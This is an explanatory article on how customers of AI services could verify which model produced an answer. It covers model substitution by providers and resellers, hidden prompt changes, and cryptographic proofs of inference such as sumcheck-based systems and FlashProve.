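# Proving which AI model answered: what cryptographic attestation needs from the provider

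## What can a customer of an AI service not check?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Few users run one themselves, because it needs specialised chips and engineering staff that most organisations lack. Instead, a company, the provider, runs the model on its own machines and sells access through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The customer names a model and sends text, and the provider returns text with a label that repeats a model's name and a count of the units to pay for. The customer has only the provider's word that the label is correct. Attestation is evidence, which someone other than the provider can check, that a stated model or program produced a stated output.

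The main worry behind attestation is substitution, where a provider serves a different, smaller or altered model under the advertised name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might happen. A provider can save money by quietly replacing a large model with a smaller one that is cheaper to run. A busy service might also send requests to a less loaded variant without intending to cheat anyone. In both cases, the customer sees only a plausible answer.

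### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every possible next token. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model computes the scores using its weights, which are numbers set during training.

The pick is usually a random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

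$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software picks the top-scoring token. Many services also exclude the least likely tokens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

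Computers make random draws with pseudo-random numbers, which a formula generates from a starting number called the seed. A model that uses these draws gives the same answer when the weights, input, settings, seed and arithmetic are all the same. A customer without the seed cannot repeat the draw. With a different seed, an honest service can give a different answer to the same question, so a changed answer does not show that the service has switched models.

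### One request, step by step

A researcher may send a medical question to a named model through a reseller, a service that passes requests to a provider and returns the answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resellers that were used in 187 academic papers and did not document where they sent requests. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them, and 11 relied on the open-source program OneAPI or its relatives, which manage access keys and route requests. An operator can use this software's ordinary routing settings to send requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one. Some of the endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested gave results consistent with this substitution.

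Reputable intermediaries also make changes that the researcher doesn't see. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signing API responses, describes gateways that fill in default settings, rewrite prompts, insert policy instructions and redact outputs.

The provider's router chooses which machines handle each request. In August 2025, Anthropic's router began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there, so some people had persistent trouble while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic attributed the problems to bugs and stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its own evaluations had missed the degradation users reported.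 Anthropic needed weeks to find the cause with full access to its machines, so a customer who saw only the answers had little chance of finding it.

Next the serving software assembles the text that the model will process. It can drop the early part of a long conversation to save memory, and the answer will then read as though the model had overlooked something. It also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the customer often never sees. Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how much one insider can do at this point. In February 2025 an employee instructed the xAI chatbot Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). Users noticed because xAI makes Grok's system prompts public. Three months later Grok began replying to users with posts about "white genocide" in South Africa.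 xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). People noticed that change because the posts were odd, but a subtler change in a prompt that nobody outside could read might have lasted much longer.

A customer also cannot check which weights the provider runs. Cai and colleagues list the possible replacements: a smaller model of the same family (such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama in place of the 405-billion one), a model from another family, a version with further training, or a quantized copy. Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers at lower precision, for instance in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory they take and slightly shifts the model's output probabilities. A dishonest provider can also send only a random share of requests to the substitute, or detect known test questions and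 send those to the real model.

A provider can also change a model's answers without replacing its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed limits on requests aimed at developing rival frontier models in the system card for Claude Fable 5, the document describing the model and its safety tests. The passage, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed modified prompts, steering vectors (numbers added to a model's intermediate values to push its output in some direction) and small add-on sets of trained weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and users would not be notified. After an outcry, the company reversed the policy within days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its reasoning that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them, whereas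 invisible ones could be narrower and ship sooner. Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff and apologised. The public learned of the limits from the company's own 319-page document, and it is hard to see how anyone could have established them from the answers alone.

A provider could silently change sampling, the drawing of tokens, for example by applying a different temperature from the one the customer set. Bugs can also alter sampling. In December 2024 Anthropic found that on one type of chip its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because different steps of the calculation ran at different precision and identified different tokens as the most probable. A later fault in the same area appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it.

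Anthropic's recent models come with classifiers, automated checks that can decline a request before the model answers or partway through. If the developer has turned on the option, a second model then answers instead. Anthropic tells users that the checks cover everything that enters the model, including search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch to a second model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents a response field that names the model that answered and a marker at the point of handover. Later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour, and the response records this too. These disclosures are useful, but they are text written by the provider, and a reseller that relays the response can change them.

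AI services charge by the token, and models that reason before answering generate many tokens that the customer never receives. The customer pays for these hidden tokens without being able to check them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of the security of model services, cites work showing that hidden tokens often outnumber those in the visible answer more than tenfold.

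### Hash, signature, commitment

Cryptography offers three tools for fixing facts about such an exchange.

A hash function turns any file, however large, into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check that they hold the same file by comparing hashes.

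A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if the message has changed at all. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed the message, but not that the message is true.

A commitment fixes a secret value without revealing it. The simplest kind is a hash of the value together with a long random number, which hides the value and prevents the hash's author from later claiming a different one. A model commitment does this for a model's weights, so a provider can publish the commitment and keep the weights private. However, the provider can still serve a different model, because the commitment isn't tied to any particular answer. Linking an answer to the committed model requires further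 evidence, and the kind depends on what the provider claims.

### Four different claims

People who ask for proof of "the model" may have any of four claims in mind.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The text came from this company's endpoint | The company's signature over request and response | Which model, prompt and settings lay behind the endpoint |
| This software was running | A hash of the loaded program, signed by the chip | Which weights the program used, unless the hash covers them |
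| The output came from these weights | A proof of the computation, or a repeat of it on a trusted copy, tied to a model commitment | Whether hidden text went in with the question, unless the evidence covers the full input |
| The model behaves as described | Tests of the model's behaviour | Whether the model in the tests is the one answering customers |

The chip signature in the software row requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. The chip can certify which software is running there.

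Proving one claim about a response does not prove the others. Guan states that a signed response does not establish which exact weights were used, whether there were hidden prompts, or whether the answer is true. For example, xAI could have signed every one of the Grok posts from May 2025, and proved that the usual weights produced them, even though the employee's instruction was in the prompt. The provider's signature alone would greatly help a researcher who bought access from a dubious reseller, however, because a reseller that had swapped in another company's model could not forge it.

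### Service integrity

Zhou and colleagues give the customer's side of the bargain a precise form, which they call service integrity. Let $M^*$ be the model in the contract, $S$ whatever actually serves the requests, and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of requests in question. Service integrity requires that for every request $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x))$$

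$S(x)$ and $M^*(x)$ are probability distributions over complete outputs, including hidden reasoning, under the published sampling settings. $D$ is a measure of distance between distributions, agreed by both sides, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance they will tolerate. $\tau_S(x)$ is the number of tokens the service actually used, $\pi$ is the published price rule, and $c$ is the amount billed. In other words, the service must give the same range of answers as the contracted model, at about the same frequencies, and charge the published price for the tokens it used.

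The tolerance is needed because the same weights give slightly different numbers on different chips or when the software groups requests differently. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on three families of chips. Cai and colleagues frame the question as a test of whether the two distributions are identical, but requiring exact equality would flag honest providers as dishonest.

A provider breaks the distance condition by covertly substituting another model or padding an answer with needless hidden tokens, and breaks the billing condition by misreporting the token count. A customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect either violation, because each output is one draw from a distribution. If the contracted model says "yes" to a question 70% of the time and a substitute says it 60% of the time, a single "yes" is almost no evidence about which model answered.

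Under this definition, a provider can comply while answering some requests with a different model. Suppose $D$ is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. If a provider sends a random fraction $q$ of requests to a substitute at distance $d$ from the real model, the mixture lies at distance $qd$ from the real model. With $d = 0.5$ and a tolerance of 0.05, the provider could swap the model on one request in ten and still comply. A customer who wants every answer to come from the contracted weights needs evidence about each answer, because the definition only bounds the average.

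### Who wants the evidence

Customers want proof of which model answered because they are paying, and researchers also want it because their results are at stake. Zhang and colleagues point out that when researchers credit their findings to a named model they reached through an undocumented reseller, neither they nor their readers can determine whether that model produced the findings.

Outside evaluators who compare models publicly met a milder version of the problem with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's own applications automatically sent flagged prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. They also had to trust that the logs were accurate.

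A regulator who holds a safety report on one model needs some reason to think the public is getting that model. But Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU's AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used.

Providers have their own uses for attestation. Undocumented resellers damage the reputation of the companies whose model names they use, and a signature would let a provider disown answers it never gave. Attestation could also help a provider detect unauthorized changes made inside the company. After the May 2025 incident, xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Checking the running prompt against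 the hash of the approved one would have flagged that change immediately. The same kind of check would not have caught Anthropic's sampling faults, because the company had deployed the faulty code itself.

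## Why can customers not produce the strongest proof themselves?

A customer who wants to show which model wrote an answer has few records to work with: the request, the text that came back, the model label, the token count and the time the reply took. Nobody can build a proof that particular weights produced the answer from those records alone. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An honest provider and a substituting provider can leave the customer with identical records.
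2. A proof about a computation requires secret data, which only the provider holds.
3. The proof also requires a fixed reference for "the model". If the weights are closed, meaning that the provider does not release them, only the provider can create that reference.

### Two providers, one answer

A toy model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, turns a question into two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It answers "No" if the score is positive and "Yes" otherwise. Provider A serves the advertised weights, (3, 1). Provider B advertises the same model but serves the weights (2, 0), which halves the number of multiplications. A customer asks both whether 91 is prime, which the model encodes as (1, 1).

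| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Score | 4 | 2 |
| Answer | No | No |
| Model label | Advertised model | Advertised model |
| Tokens billed | 1 | 1 |

The customer sees only the answer, the label and the bill, which are the same in both columns. Any test the customer runs can use only these records, so a test that passes A also passes B. The two models still differ, because on a question encoded as (1, −4), A would answer "Yes" and B would answer "No".

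Real models usually draw their answers at random, so a customer can learn something by asking many questions. If the answer distributions of two models are at total variation distance $d$, the probabilities that a test on a single answer accepts each provider differ by at most $d$. With $n$ independent answers, they differ by at most $nd$. Repeated questions can therefore give statistical evidence about a service, but they reveal little about the one answer that a researcher has put in a paper. A provider that knows which questions a tester will use can defeat even this approach. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes such a provider, which tunes a new configuration to give the old answers to those questions, so that even unlimited access to the API would not expose the change.

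Better record-keeping doesn't help much either. A notarised web session can convince other people that the text came from the provider's site, but both A and B would pass that check. B's smaller model might reply faster, but B can add a delay, and an honest service's speed also varies with load.

The premise of identical records is weakest where an API returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that these numbers fit a high-dimensional ellipse that depends on the model's weights. Two models that return the same word would therefore return different numbers, and the ellipse can identify a model even if its provider never intended to sign its outputs. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proposes a related signature that changes completely with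 any change to the weights.

This exception is real but narrow. Recovering an ellipse through a typical API takes very many queries, and the difficulty of forging one grows only polynomially with model size, which is far short of cryptographic security. Whether someone could forge a single output without recovering the ellipse is an open question for both signatures. The provider also decides which numbers the API returns. Cai and colleagues note that several major providers removed or restricted a setting for biasing token scores after researchers used it to reconstruct full probability distributions.

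### The witness and soundness

A proof of inference is meant to convince someone who does not repeat the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a proposal for proving randomly chosen parts of a model's computation, describes three steps: fix the model and the input, turn the computation into a mathematical relation, and then check a proof that the relation holds. ZKProof (2018), an effort to standardise such proofs, defines a relation as a set of permissible pairs, each made up of a public instance and a witness. The witness is the data that the prover needs to make the proof and usually keeps secret. In alinush's *(Defining) zero-knowledge proofs*, the example is a Sudoku, where the puzzle is the instance and the solution is the witness.

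Suppose that provider A has published a commitment $C$ to its two weights $w$, made by hashing them with a long random number $r$. The instance consists of the question $x$, the answer $y$ and the commitment $C$. The witness consists of $w$, $r$ and the score $s$, and the relation requires that

$$C = H(w, r), \qquad s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad y = \text{"No" exactly when } s > 0$$

Provider A can meet all three conditions with the weights (3, 1), its random number $r$ and the score 4. The customer knows only $x$, $y$ and $C$. It could invent the weights (5, 5), which also give "No", but their hash would not match $C$. Even if it guessed (3, 1), it would still need $r$.

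In a production model, the witness contains billions of weights, the intermediate values that the model computes from them, and whatever the provider added to the conversation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving individual API responses, lists hidden prompts, hidden reasoning tokens and tool call results, along with the complete token sequence. The design also commits the provider to the key that determines its random draws.

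Soundness prevents a customer from getting around the missing witness. A proof system is sound if a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Song's default target is $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, even for a provider that makes up to $2^{64}$ attempts. That bound applies only to responses in which the share of wrong computation or wrongly sampled tokens reaches a public threshold, so it does not rule out smaller deviations.

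Song requires a stronger property, knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who can reliably make acceptable proofs must hold a witness that a suitable procedure could extract from them. If a customer could make such proofs from its own records, the same procedure would extract the provider's weights from those records, even though a hiding commitment is meant to keep the weights secret.

Provider B might also hold the advertised weights (3, 1). It could answer with the cheap model, then run the advertised one and prove that it also gives "No". Song accepts this possibility, since the proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which machine produced the text. Recomputing the answer costs at least as much as honest service, so B would save nothing. B could not do this for the question encoded as (1, −4), because the two models give different answers.

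Customers can't make hardware certificates either, although these don't use a witness in this mathematical sense. The chip that signs the certificate sits in the provider's machine, and the provider chooses what software to load. Zhou and colleagues observe that a customer can't switch on the provider's trusted hardware or verify its attestation unless the provider opens up that hardware.

### A fixed reference

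Without the condition $C = H(w, r)$, the proof in the toy example would show only that some weights give "No" to this question. Provider B could prove that with (2, 0), and the customer could with (5, 5). The proof is informative only if the commitment fixes the weights before the question arrives. A customer can't compute the commitment without the weights, and can't work out the weights from a handful of answers because many sets of weights give the same answers.

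Model names are a poor substitute for a commitment. Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed identifier they could find, the system_fingerprint field that OpenAI's API returned with each response to indicate the configuration behind it. They collected 69,600 responses between March and May 2026 under six model names, always with the same prompt, a fixed seed and temperature 0. The most stable name was a dated version of GPT-4o, which users would expect to stay the same. Its responses still carried 37 different fingerprints, the most common of which appeared in only 18.8% of them, while responses under the general name gpt-4.1 carried 223.

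Changes in the fingerprint don't show that OpenAI changed the weights, because the fingerprint may also reflect hardware or serving software. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what it means, so customers can't use it as a reference. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

### Open weights and trusted copies

The argument fails most completely when a customer downloads open weights and runs the model itself. The customer then holds the entire witness, which the argument assumes only the provider has. The customer can also hash the published file to get its own reference. Zhou and colleagues describe a related arrangement, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which a closed model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. How much the customer can verify there depends on how much access the provider grants. In either case,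 the evidence covers only the customer's own installation, not answers from a public API.

More often, another company hosts the open model. Anyone can compute a commitment to public weights, so the provider is no longer the only one who can fix the reference. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for open models, works this way. The customer converts its own text into tokens and must receive the full sequence, including any system prompt the server added. If the server hides part of the prompt, its proof is for a different statement and the customer rejects it. The customer also supplies a fresh random number that fixes the seed.

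The host still holds part of the witness unless it reveals the full prompt and the seed. With both, the customer could in principle repeat the computation and make the proof. But a customer who could choose the seed afterwards could "prove" almost any short answer the model might give. For example, if a model answers "Yes" 2% of the time, about one seed in fifty produces "Yes".

Exact repetition is also difficult in practice. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries at temperature 0 to services hosting Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The services' answers never exactly matched those from local copies, probably because of differences in software and in the order of arithmetic on the chips. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a service's answers statistically with those from a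 local copy. This method tolerates randomness in individual answers but gives no proof about any one of them.

Sable also shows why a method for open weights may not work for closed ones. Each proof reveals a small part of the committed weight data. After about 19,000 proofs, a customer would expect to hold half of that data, which is enough to recover every weight by linear algebra. This does no harm if the model is public, but it would gradually expose a closed model's weights. Closed models therefore require a commitment that keeps the weights hidden through repeated proofs.

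If a trusted third party has a copy of a closed model, the provider is no longer the only one holding the witness. The third party can commit to the weights and rerun disputed answers if it also receives the hidden prompt and seed for each one. But the provider must first hand over the weights, so its cooperation is still needed, only earlier. Customers must also trust the third party. Song similarly notes that schemes in which several parties run the same model and a referee settles disagreements need at least one honest party, and that with a single closed provider there is no independent copy to compare against.

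An auditor who tests a closed model only through an API is in much the same position as a customer. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss auditors who examine a model before release and later want to know whether the public gets the same one. Without the weights or a commitment, the auditor can only compare new answers with earlier ones.

A customer of a reseller can use the original company's API as a reference. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes recording how often a trusted service gives each of several possible one-token answers, then comparing those frequencies with the reseller's. This weakens the premise of identical records, since the customer has a second set of answers from a service it trusts. The comparison can expose a dishonest reseller, but it assumes that the original company is honest, so it can't check that company.

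### How many defences can customers use?

Zhou and colleagues counted how many published defences a customer can use alone. They searched four literature databases for work up to June 2026 and found 2,316 records. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 91 studies, then added 29 by following citations and running targeted searches. Fifty of these 120 studies propose defences. One researcher recorded whether a customer could deploy each defence without the provider's cooperation, and a second independently coded a random sample of 30 of the 120 studies.

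Twenty of the 50 defences protect against a provider or intermediary. Ten of those use cryptography or special hardware, and all ten need the provider's cooperation. Customers can deploy six of the 20 on their own. Five of the six protect sensitive information in the customer's prompts. Only the sixth, model equality testing, checks which model answered, by statistically comparing a service's text with text from reference weights.

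The result of none in ten supports the argument less than it appears to. Eight of the ten are protocols that hide the customer's text from the provider while the model runs, and they do not by themselves prove which model ran. Only the other two, confidential-computing chips and a proof system called zkLLM, bear directly on the model's identity. Counting published methods also can't rule out one that nobody has invented yet, so the case for impossibility depends on the three premises.

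Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is incomplete, especially for 2025 and 2026, and that it depends on their search terms and preferred publication venues. Only seven of the 120 studies address service integrity. The coders also had to judge whether a customer could deploy each defence, and this was one of the two questions on which they agreed least. Sable and FlashProve-Next appeared after the search ended, and both still require the company running the model to make the proof.

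## How does a mathematical proof of inference work, and what must the provider supply?

A provider proves an answer by showing that it carried out the model's arithmetic correctly on the committed weights. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes such a protocol for the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. Other systems follow much the same steps:

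1. The provider converts the model to integer arithmetic.
2. It commits to the integer weights and publishes the commitment.
3. It answers the customer's request.
4. It proves each layer of the computation that led to the answer.
5. It sends the proof to the customer.
6. The customer checks the proof against the request, the answer and the commitment, on an ordinary processor.

The provider does the conversion and the commitment once for each version of the model, and the rest for each request it proves.

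The conversion is necessary because models normally compute with floating-point numbers. A computer rounds these after every operation, so the same weights can give slightly different results on different machines. A proof needs a computation with exactly one correct result. *Sable* stores each weight as an integer between −127 and 127, together with a scale that is a power of two. With a scale of 1/128, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47, which represents about 0.367. The proof covers this integer model, which sometimes picks different tokens from the original.

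Proof systems also do their arithmetic modulo a prime number $p$, so numbers wrap around to zero when they reach $p$. Sable uses a small prime, about 2.1 billion, which makes the arithmetic fast. But a wrong result that differs from the right one by exactly $p$ would otherwise pass every check, so Sable bounds every intermediate value. For instance, no sum in its linear layers can reach $2^{29}$, about a quarter of the prime.

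The provider can prove a single pass of the model over the prompt and the finished answer, rather than a separate run for each token. One pass gives the scores at every position because each position's scores depend only on the text before that position. The provider then proves that each token was chosen correctly, given the scores at its position.

### Checking a product without repeating it

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication. The layer multiplies a table of intermediate values by a table of weights. Freivalds' test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks such a product for much less work than computing it. Take

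$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

where a prover claims that $C = AB$. The checker picks a random vector, say $r = (1, 2)$, and multiplies it by $B$ and then by $A$:

$$Br = (17, 23), \qquad A(Br) = (63, 143)$$

The checker also computes $Cr$ and gets the same result, (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, $Cr$ would be (63, 145) and the checker would reject the claim.

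The vector $r = (1, 0)$ would not reveal the error. Both sides would equal (19, 43), because the zero removes the second column of $C$, which contains the false entry. If the checker draws the entries of $r$ at random modulo a large prime $p$, a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/p$, about one in two billion for Sable's prime.

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, while the test takes $3n^2$. Qwen2.5-32B, the model whose inference Sable proves, works with vectors of 5,120 numbers. For square matrices of that size, ordinary multiplication takes 134 billion multiplications and the test takes 79 million, about 1,700 times fewer.

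However, a customer cannot run this test on a closed model because both $A$ and $B$ are part of the provider's secret witness. The provider must prove that the product is correct without revealing either matrix.

Wang first compresses the whole product into one equation. After the prover has fixed the matrices, the checker picks a random number $z$ and multiplies the four entries of $C$ by 1, $z$, $z^2$ and $z^3$. With $z = 2$, they add up to

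$$19 + 2\cdot 22 + 4\cdot 43 + 8\cdot 50 = 635$$

Adding the rows of $A$ with the multipliers 1 and 4 gives (13, 18), and adding the columns of $B$ with the multipliers 1 and 2 gives (17, 23). If the product is right, these shorter lists give the same total:

$$13\cdot 17 + 18\cdot 23 = 635$$

With 51 in place of 50, the first total would be 643.

### Sumcheck

The prover must still show that a sum of products equals a stated number. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, reduces this claim to a claim about a single point.

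The prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line $a(X) = 13 + 5X$ has the value 13 at $X=0$ and 18 at $X=1$, and $b(X) = 17 + 6X$ does the same for 17 and 23. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result:

$$g(X) = a(X)\,b(X) = 221 + 163X + 30X^2$$

The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 221 + 414 = 635$. It then picks a random value of $X$, say 3, and computes $g(3) = 980$. The prover must show that $a(3) = 28$ and $b(3) = 35$, whose product is 980.

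A prover who claimed 643 would have to send a false quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 643. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. The verifier picks one point from billions, and unless it happens to pick one where the two quadratics agree, the false quadratic will have the wrong value at the chosen point and the prover will be unable to justify it.

Longer sums need more rounds because each round halves the number of terms. A sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds, and the verifier does only a few operations in each. Sable draws its random points from about $2^{124}$ possible values, so the chance of a false sum passing all 13 rounds is below $2^{-119}$.

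Two numbers are left over in the example. One of them, 28, combines the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so the prover justifies it with another sumcheck on that previous layer. The proof continues this way from the answer back to the prompt, and the customer knows the tokens of both.

The value 35 combines the weights, and the provider justifies it by opening the commitment at that point, which an ordinary hash of the weights would not allow because checking it requires the whole file. Sable treats each block of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and computes the polynomial's value at twice as many points as there are coefficients. It then hashes the values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on up a tree to a single hash, which serves as the commitment. Two different polynomials with $N$ coefficients agree at fewer than $N$ points, so changing even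 one weight changes more than half of the $2N$ values. The verifier can therefore detect a swap by checking a limited number of random positions (153 in Sable).

Openings also leak information. The 35 comes from $-2\cdot 5 - 4\cdot 6 + 3\cdot 7 + 6\cdot 8$, so a customer who sees it learns one equation in the four weights, and four independent equations would reveal them all. A zero-knowledge proof masks these values with random numbers. Sable omits the masking, so repeated proofs would expose a closed model.

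### Tables for the non-linear steps

Layers also contain steps, such as exponentials and rounding, that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. The provider publishes a table of permitted input-output pairs for these steps and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

Rounding is one step that needs the table. To divide 143 by 8, the prover supplies a quotient of 17 and a remainder of 7, and the verifier checks that $143 = 8\cdot 17 + 7$. A quotient of 16 and a remainder of 15 would satisfy the same equation, so the verifier also checks that the remainder appears in a table holding only the numbers 0 to 7.

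Sable makes about 108 billion lookups to prove a 4,096-token sequence on Qwen2.5-32B, far too many for a verifier to check one by one. It combines them with a method called LogUp, which turns the lookups into a sum of fractions. Suppose that the table holds 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 3. The prover first commits to the number of times it used each entry. The verifier then picks a random $Z$, say 5, and checks that

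$$\frac{1}{5-2}+\frac{1}{5-2}+\frac{1}{5-3} = \frac{2}{5-2}+\frac{1}{5-3}$$

Both sides equal 7/6. If the prover had used a 4 instead of the 3, the left side would be 5/3, and no counts fixed in advance could make the two sides equal, except for a few unlucky values of $Z$.

The method uses arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, so a cheating prover could hide a false value by repeating it exactly $p$ times, which makes its fractions add up to zero. With 108 billion lookups and a prime of about 2.1 billion, this would be possible, so Sable splits the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer than $p$ lookups.

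### A hash in place of the verifier's random choices

In all these examples, the verifier made its random choice after the prover had fixed its claim. This order is essential, because a provider that knew in advance that $r$ would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of $C$. But waiting for the verifier each time would be impractical. Sable's proof of a 4,096-token sequence uses about 506,000 random challenges, and the customer would have to stay online to send every one.

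The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. The prover hashes everything it has committed to and claimed so far, and uses the hash as the next challenge. The verifier later computes the same hashes and checks that the challenges match. If the provider changes the 50 to 51, the hash changes, and so does $r$.

A dishonest provider can still try many false claims in private and hope for a lucky challenge, so the error must be small enough that even a huge number of attempts is unlikely to succeed. Sable's analysis puts the error at $2^{-103}$ and multiplies it by the number of hashes the attacker computes. After $2^{64}$ hashes, the chance of success is at most about $2^{-39}$, or one in 550 billion. The analysis treats the hash function's outputs as truly random, which is a standard but unproven assumption.

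The finished proof is a file that anyone can check at any time without contacting the provider. A customer could give it to an auditor or attach it to a paper.

### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve, the largest demonstration of such a proof with public code, on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The name is easily confused with FlashProve-Next, the design by Song, an independent researcher.

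The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. They used a version that a third party had compressed to 4-bit weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means that its layers contain many sub-networks and each token uses only a few of them. The prover has to process only the 16 or 17 billion parameters that a token uses, and it loads the weights one section at a time. It therefore runs on a single H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, although the host machine needs another 260 to 290 GB.

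Anthropic measured a proving speed of about 110 tokens a second on one H100 with 24 processor cores. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and needs no graphics chip. The customer also downloads a 6.5 MB commitment, which takes the provider about 39 minutes to compute. These are the developer's own measurements.

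The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. *Sable*, which compares itself with FlashProve, reports that FlashProve proves 24 requests at once in 223 seconds and that each proof by default checks only one token, the model's top-scoring choice after the window. An H100 therefore takes nearly four minutes to authenticate 24 answer tokens.

Customers usually want the whole reply checked. FlashProve has an optional setting that does this, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that it made no measurable difference to speed. But the setting also accepts tokens other than the model's top-ranked one, within limits that the customer has to inspect. Neither this setting nor the default checks random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a valid proof of the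 shorter reply.

Proving took between 70 and 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used serving program, needed to process the same prompts. Help Net Security reported a ratio of about 72 across all runs and 94 at the heaviest load. At those ratios, vLLM spends about a tenth of a second of GPU time on each 1,024-token prompt, so a customer who takes 17 seconds to check a proof saves no time over recomputing the answer. But checking doesn't require the 400 billion weights or the eight H100s on which Anthropic ran vLLM, and customers can't recompute a closed model's answer at all.

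FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Infobae, citing the technical report, says Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes to generate could leak information about the weights, and this version doesn't protect against that. According to *Sable*, FlashProve's masking allows at most 688,127 batches per commitment, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The provider must then compute a new commitment.

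FlashProve's most unusual feature is its formal verification. The team stated the protocol in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and proved three properties: honest proofs pass, false statements fail except with negligible probability (soundness), and the proof hides the secret data. The team also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

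The Lean verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a fast C++ verifier that doesn't have the same guarantee. The two agreed on every proof the team tested, but a bug in the C++ code could still make it accept a false proof. A customer with a lot at stake could also run the proof through the Lean verifier. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so people have to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

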